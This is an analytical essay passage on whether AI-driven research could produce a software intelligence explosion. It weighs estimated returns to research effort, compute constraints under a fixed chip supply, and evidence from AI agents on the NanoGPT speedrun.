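*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive. It examines how much each improvement in AI speeds up research, rather than estimating σ. Its measure of AI progress is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. By the paper's rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

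The current gain appears to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from its AI models, which had improved by about 16 points since early 2025. That is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They also think the gain per point is rising, so acceleration could still begin soon.

In one reported test, AI agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their results leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept making progress at about $2,500 of labor for each 1% of extra speed.

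Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They cite estimates of r, the return to research effort, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI systems do all the research and nothing else limits it, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. At the average of those estimates, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

But the estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly. Some of the gains credited to researchers may have needed the additional compute, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu's model gives an idea of how much lower. At σ = 1, where compute sets no absolute ceiling, only labor's share of the research input grows, so r has to be multiplied by 1 − γ. With equal weights on labor and compute, 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.6 to 0.95, which is too low to sustain the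 acceleration. Davidson thinks returns are comfortably high enough at σ = 1, so he must be assuming a higher r or a smaller role for compute.

Running the AI researchers also takes chips, which are then unavailable for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves how best to divide chips between agents and experiments to future research.

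### What the old budgets can and can't tell us

The amount of compute used for past innovations is evidence against the assumption that useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. The transformer already needed less than 1% of the compute of the largest run, and the typical share has probably fallen since. If new ideas had always needed a fixed fraction of that compute, many of the innovations in today's models would not exist.

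These figures are much weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because the stock has never been fixed. Compute per published idea kept growing even as its share of frontier compute fell, and at no time in the record did the number of researchers grow a thousandfold without new hardware.

A rough calculation for such a period divides OpenAI's 2024 research compute among 20 million AI researchers. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on that compute, excluding final training runs, which at $2 per chip-hour pays for about 257,000 chips running all year. Each researcher would get 18 minutes of one chip a day, or roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP at 35% of peak speed. That is most of the compute used to train AlexNet, and far more than the MNIST tests of dropout took. But the median 2024 innovation in Barnett's catalog took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the daily share of 300,000 researchers.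 Ideas that show their value in small networks would remain easy to test, but someone would have to decide which other ideas got the remaining compute.

Human researchers also chose their problems while compute was growing. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the resulting progress works best in large models. Cunningham and colleagues quote the Gundlach estimates as gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which compound over ten years to about 58-fold and 9,500-fold.

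One explanation is that algorithms need growing compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon reach the point where better algorithms stop helping.

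The other explanation is that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have larger computers. If they had expected no new chips, they might have looked for better ways to train small models instead, and AI systems could do the same. Forethought therefore treats scale-dependent algorithms as a possible argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion.

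The human record may be a poor guide to AI agents in other ways. Sutskever described his limit of 7 to 10 days as a fact about human psychology, and an AI agent with good notes might handle a run that lasts for months, or thousands of short ones. It might also get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which would allow more useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's model treats that skill as constant. But the agents in the speedrun tests mostly recombined known methods and soon ran out of improvements, so a large number of them may be worth much less than the same number of good human researchers.

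Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute, then compares their progress. AI agents could replace some of the people to reduce the cost. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
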